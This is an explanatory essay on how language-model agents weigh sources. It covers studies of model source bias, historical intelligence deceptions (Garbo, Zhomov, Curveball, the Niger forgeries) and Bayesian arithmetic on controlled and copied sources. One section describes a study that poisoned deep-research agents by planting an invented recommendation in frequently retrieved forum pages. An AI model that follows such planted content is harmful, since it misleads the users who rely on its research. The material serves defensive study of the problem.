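A model may remember the reputations of real outlets, so *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources and facts. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. The test set contained 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about fictional subjects, such as people, buildings and events. The two records in a pair differed in one detail, such as a festival's budget, and both versions were equally plausible. Thirteen open-weight models chose between the two answers.

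The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed a model's answer:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither record has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a government agency and B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 0.70. The preference for the agency is the difference, 0.15, which excludes any preference the model already had for A. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first record would not be mistaken for trust in its source. The measure shows which source influences the model more, but not whether that influence is justified.

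In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last, close together. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Under the Admiralty code, all these sources would get an F, because none has a track record. The models relied instead on assumptions about types of source. Some of this is sensible, since a civil registry has better access to birth dates than a stranger online. But likely access doesn't show whether this particular registry has been accurate. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models gave it less than half the probability, whether or not the records had sources.

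### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and repeated the users' claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical records, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical records, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One record naming two users | 6.2 points |

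Both kinds of duplicate record made all the models favour social media over the government, but a single record naming two users did not. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, so copied reports are a particular danger. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

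Training worked better. The researchers kept one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, unchanged as a teacher and trained a second copy as a student. When the student saw a conflict with one record repeated, its target was the answer the teacher gave without the repetition. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. In both terms, the teacher sees the conflict without repetition. The first term preserves the student's ordinary behaviour, and the second teaches it to disregard the duplicate.

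The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and private individuals, then prompted it to consider credibility and tested it on government agencies and social media users. When an unattributed claim competed with a government source, the effect of repeating the claim fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The student kept 72.5 percent of the original preference for the government source. The training makes the model more consistent but preserves any mistakes in the teacher's ranking. The repeated claims were exact copies in a multiple-choice test, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the training would work in more realistic settings.

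### Stated and revealed preferences

The sources a model says it finds credible can differ from the ones it favours in practice. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour on 15 contrasts between types of source, making 195 comparisons across the 13 models. In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people's claims when resolving conflicts but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour, so a developer who relied on asking them would think their grading more uniform than it is.

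Models' stated rankings of real outlets also did not always match their choices. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to rank sources directly, then had them choose between stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely. In another experiment, the models chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the bias.

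Source preferences can also outweigh quality when agents run their own searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), 12 models searched for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it disfavoured, the model picked the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time. With the sources reversed, it did so 2 percent of the time. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger source preferences than older ones, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

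Song and colleagues reduced these preferences by supplying information missing from the search results, or with a prompt that countered the model's assumptions about sources. This suggests that specific instructions may work where a general warning against bias fails, although the tasks also differed.

Favouring some sources can be reasonable. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time when its name was on a health paper, but only 19 percent when it was on a computer vision paper. The Admiralty letter is less discriminating, since a harbour pilot would keep the same letter whether reporting ship movements or cabinet gossip. But a developer cannot assume that the letter a model writes down reflects the weight it gives the source, just as an agent's stated diagnosis can differ from its final answer.

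### Recalled grades and earned grades

Consider the dealer's blog that reported a 2 percent failure rate for Maker B's heat pumps. If the model remembers anything about the blog, it can produce a grade at once, but nobody can see what the grade is based on. To earn a grade, the agent would have to investigate three things:

- *Access:* did the dealer count the breakdowns, and did the count include customers who called another repair firm?
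- *Record:* did the dealer's earlier failure rates agree with field trials or recall notices?
- *Motive:* does the dealer sell Maker B's heat pumps, or receive a commission on them?

Eldifrawi and colleagues tested a way to establish a site's record automatically. Their system is not given the site's name. It uses a language model to compare each article with evidence from a Google search and to look for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. It gives recent articles more weight, and a decision tree turns the totals into a low, medium or high rating.

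The researchers tested the system on 60 sites, using articles published after the system's language model was released. Half of the sites were also new. The system matched MBFC's ratings for 92 percent of the sites. GPT-5.5, working from memory, matched about 56 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the system because its decision tree had learned from MBFC's ratings of other sites. Still, the large gap suggests that a site's articles contain a lot of information that is missing from the model's memory.

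The share of factual articles was the most important feature in the system's ratings, and page design had no effect. The system also needed enough articles from each site. It rated Fox News highly credible, while MBFC gave it a low rating, because the dataset contained only one Fox News article, which was neutral and factual. In that part of the study, the system made no errors on sites with at least eight articles. An adversary could publish eight accurate articles to earn a high rating before publishing a false one. The method also does little to measure whether a source had access to the information it reports, since an article can agree with everything on Google without its author having seen anything firsthand.

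Recalled grades can still be useful for well-known outlets. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared model-written and human-written fact-checking notes on the social network X, and found that the sites cited in the models' notes had higher ratings, among those MBFC had rated. But asking a second model to confirm a grade may add little. Yang and Menczer (2023) audited nine models in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that the models' ratings in that audit correlated at 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with human experts'.

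A developer could instead give the agent a list of trusted sites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Adding the list to the model's instructions raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12 percent to only 21 percent.

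### New and imitated sites

A new site should start at F, like any other source without a record. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* also gives an F to sources that have supplied nothing relevant before. A cooking site with an excellent record would therefore start at F if it began to report on warships.

Yang and Menczer found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information, while smaller ones were more likely to invent something. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe two errors involving Good Day Temple, a site that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates low. Google's Gemma 3 described it as an established Californian charity with a published list of board members and a four-star rating, which the researchers identify as false. Llama 3.3 gave the site the same low rating as MBFC, but for a bad reason. It could find no information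 about the site, and it treated a source that should have been graded F (reliability cannot be judged) as an E (unreliable).

A site that imitates a known outlet is more dangerous, because the model may recognise the name. Khan and colleagues found that models tended to treat an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike as long as they looked similar. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its abbreviated handle on X. The experiment used the outlet's genuine identities, but the researchers warn that impersonators could exploit the same dependence on appearance. Song and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly by putting different source labels on the same items. In every model and domain, agents selected an item more often when it carried a favoured source's label. A model could therefore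 give a convincing imitation of a B-graded source the same grade.

An ordinary program could apply the rule for F more dependably than a model. It would compare the site's exact domain with a list of sites whose records somebody has checked, and assign an F if the domain was missing. A near-copy of a famous name would get an F however familiar it looked. The program would not catch a false page on a genuine site, such as the university web pages where Dark Sourcery's operators posted scam telephone numbers. In such cases, the grade has to apply to whoever wrote the post, who will usually get an F as well.

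### The missing test

No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had language models assign Admiralty grades, or any similar pair of separate grades for source and claim. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Janku, Xiao and Caris, presents the nearest tool, VeraCTI, which is built to detect fabricated reports about computer attacks. It checks the reputation of the report's web address, looks for corroboration and combines everything into a single probability that the report is misleading. It achieved an F1 score of 0.88 on 150 reports. *LRCTI* (2025) describes a checker for the same kind of report that assesses only the content.

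The missing test would need invented sources so that models could not rely on memory. Each source would come with either an empty file or a file of 20 earlier claims, of which 18, 10 or 2 had proved correct. Its new claim would be confirmed by a separate source, consistent with earlier information, contradicted by earlier information, or impossible to compare with anything. Half the sources would have unfamiliar names, and the rest would have near-copies of famous names. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations.

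The letter should change only with the source's file, and the number only with the evidence about the claim. If the letter rose whenever the claim was plausible, the model would be linking the two grades, as the soldiers in the US Army exercise may have done. If a source with an empty file got better than an F when its name closely resembled a famous one, the model would be grading the name. Another version of the test could vary whether the source saw the event and who paid for the report, to check that the model's written reasons change with these facts.

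Each kind of file would need its own score, because a model that always answered F would get a quarter of the letter grades right. Trained officers should grade the same cases for comparison. The officers in Baker and Mace's study often graded claims differently from how their school graded them, so a model that made many mistakes might still do as well as the people it was assisting.

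## Trusted sources that an adversary controls

If a trusted informant secretly works for the other side, the other side chose the reports in the informant's record. It can supply true reports until the informant earns a high grade, then send a false one on the subject it cares about most. The navy could order the harbour pilot to report sailings correctly for four years, which would reveal little because anyone with a view of the harbour can see the ships leave. On the night the fleet sails to war, the pilot could report that it is still in port, and the false report would carry the B grade that the true ones earned.

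Intelligence officers call the true material "feed". The person who carries it may be a double agent. *Observations on the Double Agent* (Begoum, 1962) defines a double agent as someone with clandestine ties to two services who withholds significant information from one on the other's instructions. A double agent can also be an unwitting carrier whom one side manipulates. Begoum excludes fabricators who work for themselves, though their reports can do just as much damage.

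### Garbo

Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who hated the Nazis, talked German intelligence into hiring him as a spy in 1941. He told the Germans that he had moved to Britain, but he was living in Lisbon and making up his reports with the help of guidebooks. In one he described men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine. In 1942 the British security service, MI5, brought him to London, gave him the code name Garbo and assigned him a case officer, Tomás Harris, who later wrote MI5's own history of the case. Together they invented a network that grew to 27 sub-agents, and the Germans paid its expenses.

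Much of what Garbo sent was true. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he posted a letter describing a convoy that had left port in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 delayed the letter so that it arrived after the landings, with a postmark showing that he had sent it before them. His German controllers praised the report and regretted the delay. In June 1944 the Allied command let him warn of the Normandy landings a few hours before the first troops came ashore. The German radio station in Madrid did not answer at the arranged time, and the landings had begun before it took the message.

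The false report followed on 9 June. Garbo argued that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais, from an army group in south-east England that was largely fictitious. The next day the German high command cancelled the movement of an armoured division towards Normandy, and kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much Garbo influenced these decisions, because other double agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic all supported the same story, and German commanders already expected an attack at Calais. The Germans did not blame Garbo for the result, and awarded him the Iron Cross that summer.

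German intelligence could have caught Garbo early by showing his letters to somebody who had been to Glasgow, or by insisting on meeting one of his sub-agents in a neutral country. Later, his controllers needed to ask whether his accurate reports had ever been much use. The two best arrived too late for Germany to sink a ship or move a division in response, but anyone judging him by the share of his reports that proved true would have counted both as successes.

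### What a chance of control does to the likelihood ratio

The source in the earlier calculation asserted a claim 90 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, which gave a likelihood ratio of 9. Now let c be the probability that an adversary controls this source and will have it assert the claim whatever the truth. With probability 1 − c, the source behaves as before. With probability c, it asserts the claim for certain. The ratio becomes

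((1 − c) × 0.9 + c) / ((1 − c) × 0.1 + c)

At c = 0.1 this is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. The last column of the table shows the probability of a claim after the report, if it was 0.2 beforehand.

| c | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance of the report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 8.3 | 0.67 |
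| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Nearly all the damage is in the third column. A one in ten chance that an adversary controls the source almost doubles the probability that it asserts the claim if the claim is false. That chance adds little to the probability that the source asserts the claim if it is true, because that probability was already high.

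Greater accuracy cannot make up for the risk that an adversary controls the informant. If an informant reports every true claim and no false ones when free of control, the formula reduces to 1/c, which is 10 at c = 0.1 and only 3.3 at c = 0.3. At c = 0.3, proving that a good informant is in fact perfect would raise the ratio from 2.5 to 3.3, while ruling out control of a good informant would raise it to 9.

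The value of c also depends on the claim. An adversary has no reason to lie about most things, even through a source it controls completely. The harbour pilot's c might be close to zero for the arrival of a grain ship and 0.3 for the date of an attack.

### Why harmless true reports do not lower c

The probability c that an adversary controls a source can rise as the source keeps being right. Suppose a genuine informant is right about harmless matters 90 percent of the time. An adversary that wants its own informant to be trusted can do better, because it knows the answers. If the controlled informant is always right, each correct report is 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as probable from a controlled source as from a genuine one. Twenty correct reports in a row multiply the odds of control by about 8.2. If c starts at 0.1, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.91, and c rises to 0.48.

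These figures are invented, and a careful genuine source might also be right twenty times out of twenty. In that case, the reports don't change the odds that an adversary controls the source. They do show that the source is competent if it is genuine, which is a reason to raise the 0.9 in the formula but not to lower c.

To lower c, the probability that a source is controlled, an officer needs a report that a genuine source would give much more readily than an adversary would allow. True reports that an adversary would allow just as readily don't lower c, however many the source gives. Suppose a genuine agent has a 0.5 probability of revealing a real operation in time to stop it, and an adversary has a 0.1 probability of sacrificing one. A single such report multiplies the odds of control by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so c falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. If every controlled source would assert the claim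 in question, the likelihood ratio rises from 4.8 to about 7.5.

### The KGB officer who offered to spy

In 1985, Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviets who were spying for the West. As those agents disappeared, the KGB needed the CIA to believe that something other than a traitor had exposed them. In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Orleans uses published accounts to reconstruct one part of the KGB's deception.

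In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, who supervised the KGB teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, approached the CIA's station chief on a night train and gave him documents. Zhomov wrote that he was tired of the Soviet system and of his marriage, and that he would spy in return for a new life in America. The CIA accepted him and gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

His first reports were impressive. He warned that the KGB was about to send the Moscow station a series of false volunteers, and over the next months they arrived as he had described. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. He sent the false report with the list, claiming that brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work had exposed them all.

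The KGB lost little by letting the CIA have either true report. The CIA was already learning of its losses, and the KGB had staged the false volunteers so that Zhomov could expose them. The CIA feared that turning the volunteers away would endanger Zhomov, so it pretended to be fooled, and handling them took up most of the station's time.

His rank made him look genuine too. In 1971 a CIA officer, Burton Gerber, had reviewed past cases and found none in which the KGB used one of its own staff officers as bait, presumably because an officer who really defected would take so many secrets along. Gerber's colleagues turned this into a rule of thumb that the KGB never did so. Ames knew the rule, and Orleans thinks he probably passed it on. Once an adversary knows how much trust a sacrifice will earn, the sacrifice is no longer good evidence that a source is genuine.

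Several warning signs came later. Zhomov set the times and methods of contact, which ruled out a long interview. When the CIA asked questions designed to test him, he answered vaguely or said he was saving his best material until he was safely out of the country, but he never asked when that would be. A KGB defector told the CIA in 1989 that Zhomov was happily married. The CIA should have asked him hard questions early on, with consequences if he dodged them. Some counterintelligence officers wanted to do this, but managers resisted because sharp questions might "make him mad". In July 1990 the CIA arranged his escape through Estonia, and he did not turn up. The station chief soon spotted him working openly with the KGB's surveillance team.

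The CIA never fully believed Zhomov. Gerber, who by then ran the division responsible, doubted him throughout. By 1990 the few headquarters officers who knew of the case were voting after each exchange on whether he was genuine, and a majority said yes only about half the time. Orleans finds no evidence that the agency ever preferred Zhomov's explanation to the theory that there was a traitor, though the operation may have given Ames more time before the FBI arrested him in 1994.

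### Warnings that did not reach the reader

The CIA sent policymakers reports from other controlled agents of the same period. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), then the agency's director, disclosed that readers of some of the most sensitive reports were unaware that the CIA knew or suspected the KGB controlled the sources. He called this the most troubling finding.

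He later gave figures, which Risen reported in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*. The CIA had sent out 35 reports without properly disclosing that they came from Soviet double agents, and another 60 from agents it had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 went to the president. The CIA's rules allowed officers to pass on such material if they described its origin clearly. This can be sensible, because even a double agent's reports contain some truth and reveal what the adversary wants people to believe.

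In this case the last step lacked a check. Somebody in the CIA had already judged that c was high, in some cases close to 1, the value at which a report should not change the reader's opinion. A Pentagon reader who saw only that the report came from a well-placed Soviet source would have used a c near zero. Senator Arlen Specter said that the reports had exaggerated Soviet military strength and might have led to billions of dollars of unnecessary spending. Intelligence officials rejected this, and Deutch said the effects on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin".

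Three former directors objected to being blamed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, they said they could not have known the Soviets controlled the agents until they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986. That may be a fair defense of the directors, but it does not excuse officers who left out their own suspicions. Deutch responded with an independent review to tell readers more about sensitive sources. He also had analysts and counterintelligence officers help validate agents from the start of each case.

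### Curveball

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer began telling Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The BND passed summaries to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected reports from human sources for the US Defense Department. The Defense HUMINT Service circulated almost 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies, relying largely on Curveball, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The mobile factories did not exist, and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of 2005, part of President Bush's inquiry into the failure, concluded that Curveball had made the story up.

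Curveball does not fit Begoum's definition of a double agent, because the WMD Commission found no evidence that any organisation was directing him. His reports still belong in the calculation, because a fabricator who keeps asserting a claim whether or not it is true has the same effect on the likelihood ratio as a source under an adversary's control. The agencies that relied on him had done very little to find out which kind of source he was.

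The BND would not let American officers question Curveball, saying that he would refuse to talk to Americans and spoke no English. One American, a Defense Department officer working with the CIA, did meet him in May 2000, to check him for signs of an accident with biological agents that he claimed to have witnessed. The medical evidence was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover.

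Defense HUMINT made no attempt to validate Curveball. Its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that a source was validated if analysts believed the information. CIA analysts believed Curveball's information because it was detailed and technically feasible, it fitted what they already suspected, and a few other sources appeared to confirm it. But analysts can only judge whether a story is consistent, plausible and compatible with the access the source claims to have. The Commission says that the officers who collect reports must also establish that the source really has that access, test the source's reliability and motives, and make sure that no hostile service controls the source, but nobody did any of this for Curveball.

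Evidence against Curveball kept arriving. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he had described for the mobile factories. Analysts set this aside, suggesting that the Iraqis might have built a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service thought much of his reporting was probably true, but told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That December a CIA manager argued that he had become more forthcoming while he needed help to settle in his new country and less so once he had residence. She also objected that the confirming evidence proved only that he had been to a site, not that he knew what went on there. The analyst who knew the case best disagreed, and won the argument. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations.

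The word "credible" in the October 2002 assessment made matters worse by blurring the two halves of the Admiralty code. The assessment described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence agencies had "deemed credible". According to the WMD Commission, this apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take it as a judgment of his reliability, which should have been graded F. German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that they had made clear they could not verify what he said (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*).

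### How agencies validate a source

Orleans lists six traditional methods: comparing the source's reports with those from other sources, setting tasks and tests, gathering intelligence about the source, using a polygraph, following the source, and recruiting someone inside the hostile service who may know the truth. None is conclusive alone. For example, Ames passed a polygraph while he was spying. The methods are meant to answer four questions.

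The first is whether the source has *access*. An officer can establish where an informant worked, when, and what a person in that job would see. Checking access is the best protection against fabricators, but Curveball's manager at the CIA saw that proof of having visited a building does not prove knowledge of what happened inside. It protects less well against double agents, who often have the access they claim, as Zhomov did.

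Investigating *motive* means checking whether independent evidence and the source's behavior support the source's stated reason for helping. Zhomov said he wanted to escape an unhappy marriage, but a former colleague described him as a devoted husband and father, and he showed no hurry to leave. Curveball's motive was easier to see, because his cooperation changed when his situation did.

In a *test with a known answer*, the service asks the source about something the service has already learned by other means, without revealing this to the source. If the answer is harmless, the adversary will let the source give it, so a correct reply doesn't show whether the source is controlled. A better question concerns something the adversary would want to hide. A refusal or a vague reply is then evidence of control, but not proof, because a genuine source may be frightened or not know the answer.

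The last question is how much the source's true reports harmed the adversary. This test has worked best when the adversary finds it hard to release any information. Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would approve the release of even a worthless document, for fear of later being shot for treason. But the officer has to estimate the harm as the adversary would have seen it when the report was sent. The adversary loses nothing by revealing a secret that the other side already knows, sending a warning that arrives too late, or betraying an operation that exists only to be betrayed.

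An agency has to repeat these checks because a hostile service can catch a genuine agent and turn them against the agency. It also has to accept some risk of the opposite error, since officers who look hard enough for signs of enemy control can reject genuine sources as plants.

### When the grade belongs to a platform

Garbo and Harris worked for two years to be believed about Normandy, but a deceiver on the web may not need to earn a track record. Strangers write the pages on Wikipedia and Reddit, so if a model rates either platform as reliable, a first-time poster benefits from a reputation built by other people's honest contributions. A site can also change hands when its owner sells it or lets its domain name lapse, and the new owner inherits its reputation with anyone who grades sources by name.

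Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured how much research agents depend on such pages in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They gave five agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants, investments and how to cancel a subscription. They could record the searches of the three academic agents, but could see only the citations from the two commercial ones.

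| Agent | User-written share of pages retrieved | User-written share of citations | User-written pages cited for more than one question on a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 160 |
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 47 |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 18 |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 12.1% | 102 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | 0.4% | not reported |

More than half of the user-written pages that the academic agents retrieved came from Reddit. The same pages recurred even though each agent wrote its own searches. OmniThink retrieved one video for all 11 questions on comparing products, and Gemini cited a single video about cancelling an internet service 19 times. Thirty-seven user-written pages recurred within topics for both STORM and Co-STORM. An agent that runs dozens of searches may therefore appear to have consulted widely when much of its advice comes from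 a few threads.

The researchers chose topics on which people often ask each other for advice, so the shares would probably be lower for other topics, such as chemistry. Even within the sample, questions about cancelling subscriptions led to many recurring pages, while questions about weight-loss supplements led to almost none. OpenAI's agent cited only three user-written pages in 176 reports, so heavy reliance on them is not inevitable, although an agent can use a page without citing it.

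To test the effects of this reliance, Zhang and colleagues altered search results inside their own test system so that one frequently retrieved page also recommended something they had invented. Co-STORM received the altered page in about 61 percent of runs and recommended the invented item in about half of those, or about 31 percent of all runs. The academic agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may be harder to manipulate. The researchers did not run the experiment on the commercial agents, because that would have required publishing false material on the live web. Removing all user-written pages prevented the manipulation but made the reports worse. Outside the laboratory, a forum about medical supplements recognised that it had become a target after the work received publicity, and changed its moderation rules.

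A developer can keep these pages without giving every author the platform's grade. Suppose that posts on a home-heating forum generally have the likelihood ratio of 9 used above. For a post about how to bleed a radiator, c is close to zero and the ratio can stay at 9. If a post recommends a particular repair firm and gives its phone number, somebody stands to gain from a false answer. A c of 0.3 would cut that post's ratio to 2.5, but an agent that grades by platform would still use 9.

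An agent can check the author's access and motive, as it would for the dealer's blog about heat pumps. For example, an account that has only mentioned one company suggests a motive. The agent should not trust the post's recommendation more because the post answers easy questions correctly elsewhere. It should give more weight to statements against the author's interest. If the dealer who sells Maker B's heat pumps reports that they often break down in the cold, the admission may lose the dealer sales, so it is better evidence than the same dealer's claim of a 2 percent failure rate. The agent would first need to check that Maker B had not already announced a recall, because admitting a problem that customers already know about would not lose the dealer sales.

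## Corroboration and hidden common origins

An officer who fears that an adversary controls an informant will look for a second source for the informant's claim. That helps only if the second source learned the claim independently. If it got the claim from the informant, or if both got it from the same third person, the officer still has only one source for the claim.

Two reports corroborate each other only if neither derives from the other and they share no origin or coordinator. A newspaper that reprints another paper's story does not corroborate it. Two newspapers that summarise the same press release do not corroborate each other, even if neither has read the other, and nor do two double agents whose case officer gave them the same story. In circular reporting, several reports look independent but come from one origin.

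Two sources can be independent on one claim but not on another. Rival newspapers may send their own reporters to a local fire but print the same agency story about an earthquake abroad. An agent that relied on a list of independent outlets would wrongly count the earthquake story as two separate reports.

### What independence is worth

The earlier calculation began with a claim whose probability was 0.2 and a source whose report had a likelihood ratio of 9. If three such sources report the claim independently, each report multiplies the odds by 9:

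posterior odds = 0.25 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 182.25

posterior probability = 182.25 / 183.25 ≈ 0.995

Now suppose that two of the three reports are copies of the third. Once the original exists, the copies are equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds rise only to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability is 0.69, the same as with the original alone.

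Usually nobody knows for certain whether the reports are copies. Let q be the probability that all three come from one origin. The ratio for the three together is then

(q × 0.9 + (1 − q) × 0.9³) / (q × 0.1 + (1 − q) × 0.1³)

| q | Likelihood ratio of three reports | Probability after the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.69 |

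A one-in-ten chance of a common origin removes about nine tenths of the ratio, and more reports don't restore it. With q still at 0.1, ten agreeing reports have a ratio of only 40. Ten independent sources that each report a true claim 90 percent of the time would all report it only about 35 percent of the time, so complete agreement is a sign of copying.

### The Niger documents

Between October 2001 and March 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. News reports widely identified the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. One report included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons.

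Several things then seemed to confirm the deal. Reporting from 1999 showed that a businessman was arranging a visit to Niger for Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. The visit was real, but it didn't show that anyone had signed a contract, and a forger who knew of it could have invented a contract to fit it. The CIA also sent Joseph Wilson, a former American ambassador, to Niger to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract but thought an Iraqi delegation in 1999 had wanted to discuss uranium. Most analysts thought this made the original reports more credible, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it supported the bureau's view that a sale was unlikely.

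Other governments appeared to agree. In September 2002 Britain published a dossier stating that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. In November a French official told the State Department that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of the attempt. Anyone following these statements could have counted three governments and the service behind the CIA's reports as four separate sources.

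The documents behind the CIA's reports had surfaced by then. An Italian journalist got them from someone who wanted 15,000 euros, and took copies to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. A State Department analyst soon became suspicious, because one of the accompanying papers described a military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the major powers and carried the same stamp as the uranium papers. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until January. They already had the "verbatim text" and thought the documents would add nothing, although that text was only as genuine as the document it had been copied from.

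In February 2003 the United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded within a month that they were forgeries. The WMD Commission describes how the letterhead, signatures, stamps and official titles were wrong, and how the agreement cited an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The same wrong weekday appeared in the reports the CIA had circulated.

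The CIA concluded that its three reports derived from the forgeries, and it recalled them in April. The United States also learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents. By June the CIA no longer thought it had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

An official inquiry into British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction took a different view in July 2004. Britain had intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, and separate intelligence about Iraqi enquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The dossier claimed only that Iraq had sought uranium, not that Niger had sold any, and the inquiry judged that claim well founded. It added that the forged documents did not undermine the British assessment, because Britain did not have them when it made the assessment.

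The last argument is weak. The CIA had not seen the documents either when it circulated three reports derived from them. Britain's evidence was independent only if neither its sources nor the people who informed them had relied on the documents. According to *The Report* of Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, a Foreign Office minister said in July 2003 that the British assessment rested on information from another government's intelligence service, which Britain could not pass on without that government's consent. This does not contradict the 2004 inquiry, since one service can have several sources, but the restriction meant that outsiders could not trace them. In May 2004 the IAEA said that none of the information it had received from member states appeared to be based on anything other than the forged documents. Britain may have had separate evidence, but the public record does not establish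 that its sources were independent.

Rules that protect sources can hide a common origin. An intelligence service can tell an ally what it believes without revealing the source, and the ally may have heard the same thing from that source. Web publishers create a similar problem when they repeat a figure without saying where they found it.

### Support for Curveball

American officials also counted other human sources as support for Curveball, the fabricator who described mobile weapons factories. In his speech to the United Nations, quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, Colin Powell said that Curveball's account was corroborated by an Iraqi civil engineer, a source "in a position to know" and an Iraqi major who had defected.

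The major had reached the Defense Department through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, a year before Powell cited him.

Two fabricators can tell similar stories without meeting. In January 1999, United Nations inspectors reported that Iraq had once considered making biological agents in mobile facilities. Anyone who wanted to interest a Western intelligence service could have started from that idea. The report would then be a shared origin for both accounts, even though neither fabricator had copied the other.

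In Britain, a new informant described fermentation equipment for the Iraqi military that could travel on trailers or rail cars. He doubted that its supposed purpose was to make protein for food and animal feed, but he did not connect it with biological weapons. The British dossier nevertheless described the mobile laboratories as "corroborating earlier reports" of mobile weapons production. Even if the informant was honest and had never heard of Curveball, he supported only the claim that Iraq had such equipment. Before counting a second source, an agent should write out the exact claim that both sources make.

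### How language models count copies

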